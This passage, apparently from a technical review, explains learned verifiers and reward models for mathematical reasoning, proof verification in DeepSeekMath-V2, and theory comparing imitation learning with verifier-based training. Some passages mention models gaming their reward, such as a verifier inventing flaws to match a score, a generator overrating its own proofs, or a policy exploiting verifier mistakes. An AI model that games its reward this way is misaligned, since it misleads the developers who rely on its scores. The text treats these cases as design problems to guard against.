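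A verifier trained on one policy's attempts can also work on another's. In *Calibrated Reasoning*, Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier on attempts by Qwen3-8B and applied it to attempts by the larger Qwen3-32B. On the 2025 AIME, it reached 77% accuracy with three quarters as many tokens as majority voting.

A trained verifier predicts whether an answer is correct, and the prediction can be wrong. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, Tim cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to three streaming services. One costs $10, and the other two normally cost $10 each but come with a 20% discount. The attempted solution takes $10 as the normal price of the pair, which gives a discounted price of $8 instead of $16 and a total saving of $42. A verifier of the kind described above gave this solution a score of 0.999. Comparing it with an answer key would have shown the error,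 since the correct answer is $34.

Occasionally a verifier judges an attempt better than an answer key does. Cobbe and colleagues show an attempt that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Their labelling rule counts it as correct, but the verifier gave it a low score, presumably because similar reasoning had usually led to wrong answers in training. This is one hand-picked example, so we can infer little from it about how often this happens.

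### Four kinds of verifier

"Verifier" covers several models with different inputs and outputs:

| Kind | Input | Output | Needs a reference answer for each new problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome verifier | problem and attempt | one probability that the final answer is correct | no |
| Process reward model | problem and the steps so far | a score for each step | no |
| Generative verifier | problem and attempt | written reasoning, then a verdict | no |
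| Equivalence judge | problem, attempt and reference answer | whether the two answers match | yes |

The kinds of verifier overlap. *ScalePRM* (2025), for example, trains verifiers that write out their reasoning before marking each step, so they are both generative verifiers and process reward models.

**Outcome verifiers**, as defined in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), are what the recipe above produces.

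**Process reward models** score individual steps, but the term has two meanings, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out. The score can estimate whether a step is correct, or the chance that continuing from it will lead to the right answer. In the cookie problem, the line "4 × 2 = 8 dozen" is correct, so it should score high under the first meaning. But only two of the policy's eight attempts went on from there to the answer 6, so its score under the second meaning should be about 0.25.

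The two meanings need different labels. For step correctness, the usual label is the position of the first wrong step, because correctness becomes ambiguous after that. (If an attempt has wrongly arrived at 0.5, it is unclear whether "so each person eats half a cookie" is a mistake.) People can supply these labels, but slowly. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) calls the cost of annotation the bottleneck and names Math-Shepherd as the method that automated annotation. Math-Shepherd uses Monte Carlo estimation, which samples several continuations from a step and counts how many reach the reference answer. This needs only an answer key, but it measures the chance of success, which also depends on how good the policy is.

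In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), verifiers trained on step labels were better at choosing among 500 attempts than verifiers trained on outcome labels, at every training set size. A large process reward model, rather than people, supplied the step labels for that comparison. The paper cautions that wrong reasoning may lead to right answers unusually often in MATH, the dataset it used, which would put outcome labels at a disadvantage because they are based on final answers.

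Ranking whole attempts requires combining the scores of their steps. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) multiplies them. Five steps that each score 0.95 give 0.77, while 20 such steps give 0.36, so multiplying favours short solutions unless good steps score very close to 1.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to get step scores without step labels. Its verifier writes out its reasoning, scores every step and then gives an overall verdict, and training rewards only the verdict. This can improve the step scores when a correct verdict depends on following the steps, but if the verifier could reach its verdict by a shortcut, the reward would do little to make those scores accurate.

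**Generative verifiers** use the language model's ability to produce text. In the simplest version, Zhang and colleagues add the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" after the attempt and take the probability of the token "Yes" as the score. In the more useful version, the model first writes an analysis of the attempt. Different samples of the analysis can lead to different verdicts, so Zhang and colleagues average the probability of "Yes" over 32 of them. On the streaming problem, the average was 0.0015 because the analysis took the word "each" into account.

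Training this version requires example analyses. A model can write them, but keeping only those with the correct verdict is not enough, because a guess is right half the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the model that wrote the analyses a reference solution with the correct final answer, which made errors easier to find. They left the reference solution out when they trained the verifier.

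Garg and colleagues trained their verifier with reinforcement learning, so they didn't need example analyses. Their verifier reads two attempts at a problem, reasons about them and rates each from 0 to 10. The reward compares the ratings with the attempts' 0/1 labels using a version of cross-entropy. A rating of 10 for a wrong attempt contributes about −2.3 to the reward and a rating of 5 contributes about −0.7, so the reward favors ratings near the middle when the verifier is uncertain.

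**Equivalence judges** solve a much narrower problem. *E$^3$-Orch* (2026), a paper on coordinating AI agents, reprints the prompt for one called CompassVerifier. The prompt instructs the model to treat the standard answer as always correct, compare only the final answers, and ignore errors in the reasoning. Such a judge could accept "so the answer is 6", which the strict extractor rejected because the answer was not boxed. In *CompassVerifier* (2025), models trained by GRPO with this judge as the reward did better than models trained with the rule-based checker Math-Verify.

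Matching answers can still require judgement. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) gives the example of 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π, which may count as the same answer for some questions but not others. An equivalence judge that handles such cases well makes grading against an answer key more accurate, but it still needs ground truth for every problem, so it cannot grade problems outside the key.

### DeepSeekMath-V2: a verifier for proofs

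Matching final answers can't show whether a proof is valid. Any attempt to prove that √2 is irrational can end with "so √2 is irrational", whether or not the argument works. Lean can check proofs written in its formal language, but most mathematics is written in ordinary prose. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier for prose proofs and used it to reward a proof generator. They had found that models trained on final-answer rewards often wrote invalid proofs and often accepted invalid proofs as correct.

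Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 proof problems from olympiads and similar contests and had a model write and repeatedly revise proofs for them. Mathematical experts then graded a sample of these proofs to provide the starting labels. They gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a broadly sound proof with small errors or omissions, and 0 to a fatally flawed proof.

**The verifier learned to list a proof's flaws and then give a score.** Its reward was $1 - |s' - s|$ if the output had the required format, where $s$ is the expert's score and $s'$ is the verifier's. The verifier could therefore earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the flaws.

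**A second model checked the criticisms.** Experts also graded the verifier's analyses, and Shao and colleagues trained a "meta-verifier" on those grades. It assesses whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward became

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot \big(1 - |s' - s|\big) \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

Because the terms are multiplied, a correct score with worthless criticisms receives no reward. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on held-out proofs, and the scores were no less accurate. The meta-verifier produced both these quality ratings and the training reward, so part of the rise may come from the verifier adapting to the meta-verifier.

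**The verifier then supplied the generator's reward.** The generator wrote a proof followed by an assessment of that proof in the verifier's format. Shao and colleagues added the self-assessment because the generator, when asked to write and check a proof in one go, had tended to call it correct even when the verifier easily found errors. The proof's score made up 76% of the reward. The other 24% depended on whether the self-assessment agreed with the verifier and whether its criticisms were justified. If the verifier scored a proof 0, claiming a perfect score earned 0, while an accurate self-assessment with justified criticisms earned 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment earned 1.

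**Extra computation replaced the human graders.** As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and labels for updating the verifier became harder to obtain. Shao and colleagues generated many independent analyses of each new proof and had the meta-verifier check every analysis that reported a flaw. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed no flaws, the proof received a score of 1. They discarded the remaining cases or sent them to experts. This procedure supplied all the new labels in the last two rounds of training, and they report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement.

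The procedure works because finding a flaw is harder than confirming one that someone has pointed out. Suppose one analysis has a 20% chance of spotting the flaw in a proof. If the analyses are independent, the chance that 16 of them all miss it is 0.8¹⁶, or about 3%. But if the verifier systematically misses that kind of flaw, the analyses aren't independent, and extra ones help much less.

For the contests, the system started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each. It revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a gold-medal result. At the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four problems and earned partial credit on a fifth, also enough for gold. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best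 human score was 90. Human experts graded the proofs, so these results don't depend on the verifier's scores. But they reflect both training and a very large search, so we can't tell from them how much the verifier contributed as a reward.

### Proof verifiers in 2026

Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, trained a version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra with mostly the same reward design, but without the self-assessment. They chose 9,597 problems that the starting model solved in one to three of four attempts, which avoids many groups in which every attempt gets the same reward. Their full system, which also used two other versions of the model, scored 30 out of 42 at IMO 2026, one point above the gold threshold.

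The contest also independently tested the verifiers. The system's own scores implied a total of about 32 points, and a separate jury of models reached about the same figure, but the official graders gave 30. The whole difference came from problems 3 and 6, where both the system and the jury gave too much credit to proofs that earned one point each from the official graders. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this to a blind spot that the models share, which adding more analyses does not fix.

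Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, trained a verifier for university-level proofs with far fewer labels than Cobbe and colleagues used, but each label required expert work. They started with about 2,000 proofs that experts had annotated in full. Most of these proofs were wrong because the team had chosen difficult cases, and training on them alone would have pushed the verifier towards rejecting everything. So they had models repair faulty proofs using the experts' suggested corrections, and added about 1,200 repaired proofs as positive examples. The reward measured both whether the verifier's verdict was right and how well its analysis agreed with the experts'.

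Because untuned models tend to accept flawed proofs, Kong and colleagues run their verifier eight times on each proof and accept it only if all eight runs do. This rule also rejects more valid proofs. If each run accepts a given valid proof with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the proof passes all eight only 66% of the time. On held-out proofs, the pipeline reached an F1 score of 82.1, well above that of GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting. F1 penalizes both accepting flawed proofs and rejecting valid ones.

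### How many labels does it take?

*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) studies verifier training as a problem in learning theory. The learner has a set $H$ of candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect. It receives random traces, each labelled as correct or with the position of its first wrong step, and picks any candidate that agrees with all the labels.

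Suppose that a candidate errs on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of traces. The chance that it agrees with all $m$ labels is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $|H|$ such candidates, so the chance that any of them survives is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. To keep this below $\delta$, it is enough to have

$$m = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln |H| + \ln \frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

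With an error rate of 5% and a 1% risk of failure, the formula gives 369 labelled traces for a million candidates and 645 for a trillion, so the number of labels can grow far more slowly than the number of candidates. For infinite sets of candidates, Balcan and colleagues replace $\ln|H|$ with the product of the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible the set is, and the logarithm of the maximum number of steps. Large neural networks are extremely flexible, so the formula doesn't give us reason to expect that a few hundred labels will be enough in practice.

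The guarantee applies only to traces from the same distribution as the training data. A policy that revises its attempt whenever the verifier rejects it will soon produce traces unlike the training data, and it stops when the verifier accepts one. That trace may be correct, or the verifier may have accepted it by mistake.

Balcan and colleagues therefore also consider a stronger goal, a verifier that accepts no faulty trace on most problems. If each problem has only a few correct solutions and the learner sees all of them, the number of examples needed still grows with $\log|H|$. If there are many correct solutions and the learner sees only one at random per problem, the number can grow in proportion to $|H|$. With a million candidate verifiers, that could mean about a million examples instead of hundreds. Most mathematics problems have many correct solutions, so the second case seems more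 realistic.

*Verify to Amplify* (2026), by the same researchers, gets around this by allowing the verifier a limited number of mistakes and counting wrong acceptances separately from wrong rejections. Accepting a wrong step lets later steps build on it, while rejecting a correct one often requires only another try. For some sets of candidates, allowing one more wrong acceptance removes an arbitrarily large number of wrong rejections.

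They also compare two sources of training data. The verifier can learn from traces produced while it gives feedback to the policy, or from recorded interactions between the policy and an expert verifier. With the same number of examples, the recorded data can lead to a higher rate of wrong acceptances, by a factor proportional to the VC dimension. In their construction, the learned verifier wrongly rejects a correct step, and the policy then writes a response that it would almost never have written for the expert. This response contains an error that was almost absent from the recordings.

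### Which attempts are worth labelling?

In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) tested a related idea on small computer programs, which can be run to see how good they are. They first trained a simple verifier on 500 random programs, then collected more labels in two ways. One was to label more random programs. The other was to label the programs that the current verifier scored highest, retrain it, and repeat.

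The verifier's score compares the quality of its choices with those of a perfect checker, where 1 is perfect. The verifier reached 0.617 with 150 labels on its own top choices, but only 0.595 with 1,500 labels on random programs. In a larger replication, 300 labels on selected programs beat 3,000 on random programs. Labelling the programs the verifier was most uncertain about, a common strategy for saving labels, was barely better than choosing at random.

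This makes sense because people use verifiers to pick the highest-scoring attempts. If a verifier overrates cookie solutions that end in a whole number, those solutions rise to the top of its ranking, and labelling them exposes the mistake. A random sample consists mostly of attempts the verifier would never have picked, so correcting their scores changes little. *$V_1$* (2026) reports a similar result for a language model that learns to write programs and to compare them. Training the model to compare its current attempts worked better on every benchmark than training it to compare attempts collected beforehand from the base model.

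The tenfold saving did not carry over to real code. On human-written Python programs, Reddy M and Karmakar's verifier scored 0.144 with 240 labels on programs it selected and 0.170 with 720 labels on randomly chosen ones, a difference well within the noise. The verifier was so weak that the programs it selected were hardly more informative than any others. A new verifier probably needs a fair number of labels on randomly chosen programs before its own selections become the best ones to check.

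## Why might correctness labels teach more than worked solutions?

A worked solution contains much more information than a correctness label. The written answer to the cookie problem spells out every step, while a label is a single number. Even so, in the theorem of Setlur and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, labels can gain on worked solutions as the token budget $H$ grows. ($H$ is the largest number of tokens the model may generate on one problem. Balcan and colleagues use the same letter for a set of verifiers.)

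The argument starts from the variety of correct solutions. An expert might sometimes solve the cookie problem by multiplying straight through, reaching 6 at token 200. Other times the expert might set up an equation, abandon it, start again and reach 6 at token 900. Both traces are correct, so SFT raises the probability of both. To imitate the expert well, a student has to learn how often the expert takes the detour and take it just as often, even though that frequency is irrelevant to solving the problem.

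A learner with rewards doesn't need to know the expert's habits. Once it learns from the labels that the direct route gets a higher reward, it can take that route every time. This difference can matter more for long reasoning traces, because a model that can use thousands of tokens can try several approaches, backtrack and recheck its work in many different orders.

### A reward for solving the problem early

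To make this precise, Setlur and colleagues use what they call a bi-level reward. It is 0 at each token until the trace reaches a correct solution and 1 at every later token. The reward of the whole trace is the sum:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t, \qquad r_t \in \{0,1\}, \qquad r_{t+1} \geq r_t$$

With a budget of 1,000 tokens, attempts at the cookie problem would score as follows:

| Attempt | Plain 0/1 verdict | Bi-level reward |
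|---|---|---|
| reaches 6 at token 200 | 1 | about 800 |
| reaches 6 at token 900 | 1 | about 100 |
| answers 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| needs 1,100 tokens to reach 6 | 0 | 0 |

Besides the verdict, this label records when the attempt solved the problem. A binary search can find that point with about $\log H$ calls to a checker per trace, or about 12 calls for a budget of 4,096 tokens. It checks whether the first half of the trace already contains a solution, then repeats on the half where the reward switches from 0 to 1. The checker must be able to judge unfinished attempts, and a solved attempt must stay solved, so the reward remains 1 even if the model reaches 6 and then abandons that answer.

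Expected reward therefore differs from accuracy. A policy that always reaches 6 at token 900 solves every problem and gets a reward of about 100. A policy that reaches 6 at token 200 one time in five, and otherwise fails, gets about 160 on average. The second policy counts as better under the theory, although most users would prefer the first. Every "shortfall" in the theorems is a difference in this reward, so it is measured in tokens.

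### Heterogeneity: how much the choice of route matters

Let $Q_\pi(x, y_{<t}, y_t)$ be the reward that policy $\pi$ can expect from token $t$ onwards if it has written $y_{<t}$, writes $y_t$ next and then finishes the trace in its usual way. Setlur and colleagues define the heterogeneity $\sigma_\pi$ of the policy on problem $x$ by

$$\sigma_\pi^2(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim \pi}\Big[\, \mathrm{Var}_{y_t \sim \pi}\big(Q_\pi(x, y_{<t}, y_t)\big) \Big]$$

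At each token, the variance inside the brackets measures how much the choice of that token affects the expected reward. Suppose the base model takes the direct route and the detour with equal probability, and one token decides between them. At that token, $Q$ is 800 or 100, with a mean of 450, so the variance is $350^2$. No other token affects when the trace reaches 6, so the other variances are zero and $\sigma$ is 350. A choice between two routes that differ in wording but reach 6 at the same token would add nothing to $\sigma$.

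A lemma in the paper shows that $\sigma^2$ equals the variance of the whole trace's reward, given the problem. Each token raises or lowers the expected total reward, and these changes sum to the difference between the final reward and the reward expected at the start. Changes at different tokens are uncorrelated, so their variances sum to the variance of the final reward. Anyone who can sample and label many attempts at a problem can therefore estimate its heterogeneity without computing any $Q$.

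The strongest results need heterogeneity of order $H$, meaning that $\sigma$ stays a fixed fraction of the budget as the budget grows. The two-route model doesn't meet this condition, because if its limit rose from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens, its solutions would still arrive at tokens 200 and 900, and $\sigma$ would stay at 350. $\sigma$ does grow in proportion to the budget if the model uses the extra tokens for longer detours, or if some attempts fail altogether. For example, a model that solves 80% of its attempts almost at once and never solves the rest has rewards near $H$ and 0, so $\sigma$ is about $0.4H$.

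### Anti-concentration: whether good attempts turn up

The theory also has to limit how good the expert can be, since labels on the base model's attempts could hardly compete with an expert who knows methods the base model never tries. Setlur and colleagues consider experts within a fixed distance $\kappa$ of the base model, measured by the chi-squared divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_b}\left[\left(\frac{\pi_e(y \mid x)}{\pi_b(y \mid x)} - 1\right)^2\right] \leq \kappa$$

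Suppose the base model takes the direct route 50% of the time and an expert takes it 55% of the time. The probability ratios are then 1.1 for the direct route and 0.9 for the alternative, which gives a divergence of 0.01.

This limit caps the expert's gain over the base model. The gain is the average, over the base model's traces, of $(\pi_e/\pi_b - 1)(r - m)$, where $m$ is the base model's average reward on the problem. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds this by $\sigma_b\sqrt{\kappa}$. In the example, the cap is 350 × 0.1 = 35 tokens. The 55% expert reaches it exactly, with an average reward of 485 against the base model's 450.

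Anti-concentration requires the base model to produce attempts at least this good with a probability of at least $c$:

$$\Pr_{y \sim \pi_b(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\, r(x,y) \geq m + \sigma_b(x)\sqrt{\kappa} \,\Big] \geq c$$

Half of the two-route model's attempts earn 800, well above the threshold of 485, so $c$ is 0.5. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, $c$ can't be more than about one in a million. It takes roughly $1/c$ attempts to get a good one, so when $1/c$ is large, most attempts will be labeled as failures. On MATH, Setlur and colleagues put $c$ at about a quarter of the model's accuracy.

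### Why imitation learns slowly in the worst case

An example with two rewards and an expert for each shows why the imitator has difficulty. Under the first reward, route A solves the problem at token 200 and route B at token 900. The second reward reverses these times. The base model takes each route half the time, while each expert takes the route that is faster under its own reward 55% of the time.

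A verifier-free learner is given the routes but not the rewards, so it can infer which route is faster only from which one appears slightly more often. Among 100 expert traces, we expect 55 A's under the first reward and 45 under the second, and chance moves the count by about 5 either way. A learner that goes with the majority will pick the wrong expert about 16% of the time. When it does, it will take the faster route 45% of the time instead of 55%, which lowers its expected reward by 70 tokens. Averaged over right and wrong picks, its shortfall is about 11 tokens.

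More data helps slowly. With four times as many traces, the learner could identify a 55% expert more reliably, but it would still be wrong 16% of the time about an expert who takes the faster route 52.5% of the time. Each mistake would cause half as large a shortfall, so the average shortfall would also halve. For every $n$, some pair of experts differs by just enough to produce this error rate, so the worst-case shortfall shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$.

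Setlur and colleagues prove this for a larger family of experts and rewards. Whatever verifier-free method one chooses, some member of the family gives it a shortfall of order $\sigma_b/\sqrt{n}$, which is of order

$$\frac{H}{\sqrt{n}}$$

when heterogeneity is of order $H$. The technique comes from Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, a study of how imitation scales with the length of a task. They analyse the same loss as SFT and prove that the imitator's shortfall is at most of order $\sigma_e\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/n}$, plus a term that shrinks like $1/n$. Here $\sigma_e$ is the expert's heterogeneity and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses among. They also prove a lower bound that matches the main term. SFT is therefore not an especially bad way to imitate. In the worst case, other ways of using the same traces have the same difficulty.

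### Why a label can rule out more

One correctness label is enough to rule out a candidate verifier that scores the labeled attempt wrongly. But one worked solution can't rule out the hypothesis that an expert takes route A 50% of the time rather than 55%, because either expert would sometimes take route A and sometimes route B.

This greatly affects how much data is needed. Telling a 55% habit from a 50% habit, with a 1% chance of error either way, takes about 2,200 traces, and telling 51% from 50% takes about 54,000. Ruling out a verifier that errs on 5% of attempts, with a 1% chance of missing it, takes 90 labels, and ruling out one that errs on 1% takes 459. A difference five times smaller therefore takes about 25 times as many traces but only about five times as many labels.

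The verifier-based method in the proof makes direct use of this:

1. Sample $n$ traces from the base model and have the ground-truth check record when each one solved its problem.
2. Start with a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate verifiers, each of which predicts the bi-level reward of any trace. Keep every candidate that fits all $n$ labels, and call the surviving set $\mathcal{R}_n$.
3. Evaluate each possible policy by the surviving verifier that gives it the lowest expected reward, and return the policy for which this lowest value is highest:

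$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}_n} J_r(\pi)$$

$J_r(\pi)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ according to verifier $r$. The minimum makes the method pessimistic, and it has a practical purpose. Suppose the base model has a third, very rare way of answering the cookie problem, which it uses once in 10,000 attempts and which is always wrong. The chance that it never appears among 4,096 labelled attempts is about 66%. In that case, two verifiers could both fit the labels perfectly:

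| Policy | True reward | Score from accurate verifier | Score from faulty verifier | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always the direct route | 800 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| always the detour | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| always the rare way | 0 | 0 | 990 | 0 |

A learner that kept only the faulty verifier and maximised its score would switch to the rare route and earn no reward. The pessimistic method chooses the direct route, on which all surviving verifiers agree.

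### From surviving verifiers to the H/n bound

If the true reward is one of the candidates in $\mathcal{R}$, then by the counting argument from the theory of learned verifiers, with probability at least $1-\delta$ every surviving verifier errs on at most a fraction $\ln(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)/n$ of the base model's traces. This bound applies to the base model's traces, but the method also requires a way to tell whether the verifiers are reliable on traces from a better policy.

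Anti-concentration provides one, because at least a fraction $c$ of the base model's attempts score above the threshold $m + \sigma_b\sqrt{\kappa}$. The policy that samples from the base model until an attempt passes this threshold does at least as well as any expert the theory allows. Its probability of producing any given trace is at most $1/c$ times the base model's. If a verifier errs on a small fraction of the base model's traces, it therefore errs on at most $1/c$ times that fraction of this policy's traces, and each error reduces the reward by at most $H$.

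So even the most pessimistic surviving verifier gives this policy a score close to the expert's reward. The method returns a policy whose lowest score is at least as high. Because the true reward is among the survivors, the real performance of the returned policy can't be below that lowest score. Putting these together gives

$$J(\pi_e) - J(\hat{\pi}) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{c} \cdot \frac{H}{n} \cdot \ln\frac{|\mathcal{R}|}{\delta}$$

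This is the verifier-based bound up to constants: $H/n$, multiplied by $1/c$ and a logarithm.

The theorem therefore concerns a verifier trained on scarce ground-truth labels. The check labels $n$ attempts, and the surviving verifiers then supply all the scores used to choose the policy. In reinforcement learning against an answer key, however, every verdict comes from the key itself, and the algorithm never trains a verifier to predict it. The theorem suggests why such verdicts could be informative, but it doesn't bound how well this kind of training performs.

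The guarantee from Setlur and colleagues allows the verifier to misjudge some traces, provided that the base model rarely produces them. The pessimistic choice of policy keeps the final model from depending on those traces. This requires much less of a verifier than accepting no faulty trace. Balcan and colleagues found that learning a verifier that meets the stricter requirement can take a number of examples proportional to the number of candidates.

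### The gap at H = n = 4,096

With a budget of 4,096 tokens, 4,096 training examples, and constants and logarithms omitted, the two bounds are:

- imitation: $H/\sqrt{n} = 4{,}096/64 = 64$ tokens
- verification: $H/n = 4{,}096/4{,}096 = 1$ token

The difference between the bounds is of order $H/\sqrt{n}$, since $H/n$ is much smaller when $n$ is large. Setting $n = H$ turns $H/\sqrt{n}$ into $\sqrt{H}$. This is the sense in which imitation falls further behind as budget and data grow together:

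| Budget and number of examples | Imitation | Verification | Imitation shortfall as share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 32 | 1 | 3.1% |
| 4,096 | 64 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 16,384 | 128 | 1 | 0.8% |

The last column shows that the gap shrinks relative to the largest possible reward, which quadruples when the budget quadruples, while the gap only doubles. If the budget grows while the number of examples stays at 4,096, the imitator's shortfall remains at about 1.6% of the budget. By the theorem, an imitator needs about $1/\epsilon^2$ examples to reduce the shortfall to a fraction $\epsilon$ of the budget, while the verifier-based method needs about $1/\epsilon$.

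The omitted factors matter at this size. With a million candidate verifiers and a 1% risk of failure, the logarithm is about 18. If $c$ is 0.5, the verifier-based bound becomes 37 tokens instead of 1. If $c$ is 0.1, a quarter of the accuracy of a model that solves 40% of problems, the bound becomes 184 and exceeds the imitator's 64. The imitator's shortfall of $\sqrt{H}$ would exceed 184 only when budget and data both passed about 34,000. Because 184 is an upper bound, the method may do far better, and the lower bound has unknown constants as well. The theorem establishes how the two shortfalls grow, but it does not predict a ratio of 64 to 1 for any particular model.

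### Speed or correctness?

In the hard cases of the lower-bound proof, every trace solves its problem within the first half of the budget. The expert is always right, and so is any student that imitates it even roughly. The student does worse only in speed, because it takes slow routes more often than the expert does.

Under a plain 0/1 verdict, all those traces would score 1 and the gap would disappear. The analysis by Foster and colleagues supports this. They show that heterogeneity is at most the variance of the total reward. An expert who is always correct earns 1 every time under a plain verdict, so the variance is zero and the $1/\sqrt{n}$ term in their bound vanishes, leaving only the $1/n$ term. They also show that imitation achieves the faster rate, $H/n$, when the expert is deterministic, meaning it always writes the same next token after the same text. One trace can then refute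 a wrong hypothesis about the expert, just as one label can refute a wrong verifier.

The bi-level reward is a sensible measure, and the gap is relevant, if developers care about how many tokens a model needs. But if they care only whether the answer is right, and they have solutions from an expert who is always right, this theorem gives no reason to expect imitation to need the square of the amount of data. The theorem still matters for experts who sometimes fail. When answers are graded only as right or wrong, an expert with 80% accuracy has a heterogeneity of 0.4, which is small but not zero.

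Later theoretical work also finds a gap between learning from demonstrations and learning from feedback, without assuming a reward for speed, though in different settings. In the hard case from *Verify to Amplify*, by Balcan and colleagues, a learner needs about 100,000 recorded interactions but only about 2,000 with live feedback, ignoring constants and logarithms. These figures assume a VC dimension of 100 and limits of 0.1% on wrong acceptances and 10% on wrong rejections. The saving comes from tolerating many wrong rejections, so it would shrink if they had to be as rare as wrong acceptances.

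*When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) distinguishes three ways to learn from an expert: demonstrations, verdicts on a pool of examples collected beforehand, and interaction. It proves that their data requirements differ even in a two-dimensional example. The paper's demonstrations are examples that a perfect verifier has accepted, so a learner given only these never sees a rejection. The paper also cautions that a lower bound on imitation for its objective does not necessarily hold for other measures of success at the task, and this caution applies to the bi-level reward too.

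### What the other assumptions do

**The lower bound is a worst case.** It shows that for each imitation method some combination of expert and reward is hard, but not how common such combinations are. The family includes reversed rewards, so the learner starts with no information about which traces solve the problem sooner. A pretrained language model usually has some, because it was trained on a great deal of arithmetic and can often recognise where a solution to the cookie problem states its answer. A developer could also keep only the expert's shortest solutions, which requires no labels on the student's attempts. Imitation can therefore work much better in practice than in the worst case. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, 2026) found that training on 1,200 correct demonstrations nearly solved its benchmark, after which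 verifier-based training brought no detectable improvement on problems of the same kind.

The proof also requires the imitator to return a policy from the family it is choosing among. In the two-route example, this means taking one route 55% of the time and the other 45%. Without that restriction, the learner could always take the route that appears more often in the traces. With 100 traces from the 55% expert, it would pick the direct route about 84% of the time and earn about 690 tokens on average, compared with the expert's 485. This strategy works only because the expert is known to favour the direct route, and it would do badly with an expert who usually took the detour. The policy used to derive the verifier-based bound can put all its probability on the direct route, so some of the gap may come from the freedom each learner has as well as the data it receives.

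**The expert stays close to the base model.** This assumption is reasonable if the traces come from a slightly better version of the same model, but less so for distillation from a much stronger teacher. The teacher may solve problems on which every attempt by the base model fails, and labels of 0 don't show how to solve them. In the theory, $c$ is then close to zero, so the factor $1/c$ makes the verifier-based guarantee useless. A single trace from the teacher could still show the student the missing step. The comparison is therefore most informative about problems that the base model already solves some of the time. Even there, the theorem only guarantees performance close to that of the best nearby expert, which in the two-route example means 485 tokens out of a possible 1,000.

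**The verifier-based algorithm is idealised.** It assumes that the true reward is among the candidate verifiers. It has to find every candidate that fits the labels, then search all policies for the one with the best worst-case score across those candidates. Nobody can do these searches with neural networks that have billions of parameters. A developer would normally train one verifier, which fits the labels only approximately, and improve the policy by gradient steps, which can stall or lead the policy to exploit the verifier's mistakes. The upper bound shows that $n$ labels contain enough information to get close to the expert, but not that an algorithm such as GRPO extracts it. The lower bound is more robust because it applies to every verifier-free method that meets its conditions, however much computation the method uses.

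Heterogeneity also affects practical algorithms. In Setlur and colleagues' experiments, SFT did better than verifier-based training on problems where the base model's heterogeneity was low, as one would expect if verifier-based training helps by favouring the better routes.

**The theory counts an expert trace and a labelled attempt equally.** Both bounds use the same $n$, which counts complete expert solutions in one and labelled attempts by the base model in the other. With an answer key, a label is usually much cheaper than an expert solution, which would strengthen the case for verification. Labelling 4,096 attempts with a budget of 4,096 tokens takes about 49,000 calls to the checker, which is very little work for a program that compares strings. For prose proofs, however, an expert may need to read the whole attempt and find its flaws, and a stronger model might write a correct proof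 for less than the expert's time would cost.

How much the price matters depends on the factors that the simple comparison leaves out. To match the verifier-based method's shortfall of 1 token, an imitator would need $H^2$, or about 17 million, expert traces instead of 4,096. To match the more cautious figure of 37 tokens, it would need about 12,000, three times the number of labels. If expert traces cost a tenth as much as labelled attempts, imitation would be cheaper in the second case but far more expensive in the first. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field's open problems, lists a basic question that remains unanswered: when are 0/1 rewards statistically sufficient, and when does a learner need richer supervision such as worked solutions?

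## Can correct demonstrations be enough on their own?

Training a policy through a learned reward model tends to produce better models than fitting the policy to the data directly. Yet if the policy and the reward model start from the same pretrained model and use the same data, the reward model can't contain more information about the task than the data does, and sampling from the policy doesn't add any. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask what explains the improvement. If the reward model helps only by making better use of the data, a good enough algorithm might also learn from correct demonstrations without any labels.

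### When the detour changes nothing

Swamy and colleagues study preference finetuning, where the data are pairs of completions and one completion in each pair is marked as better. The direct route uses a method such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred completion relative to the other one. The two-stage route fits a reward model $r$ to the pairs and then trains the policy against it. Both usually assume that people prefer completion $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

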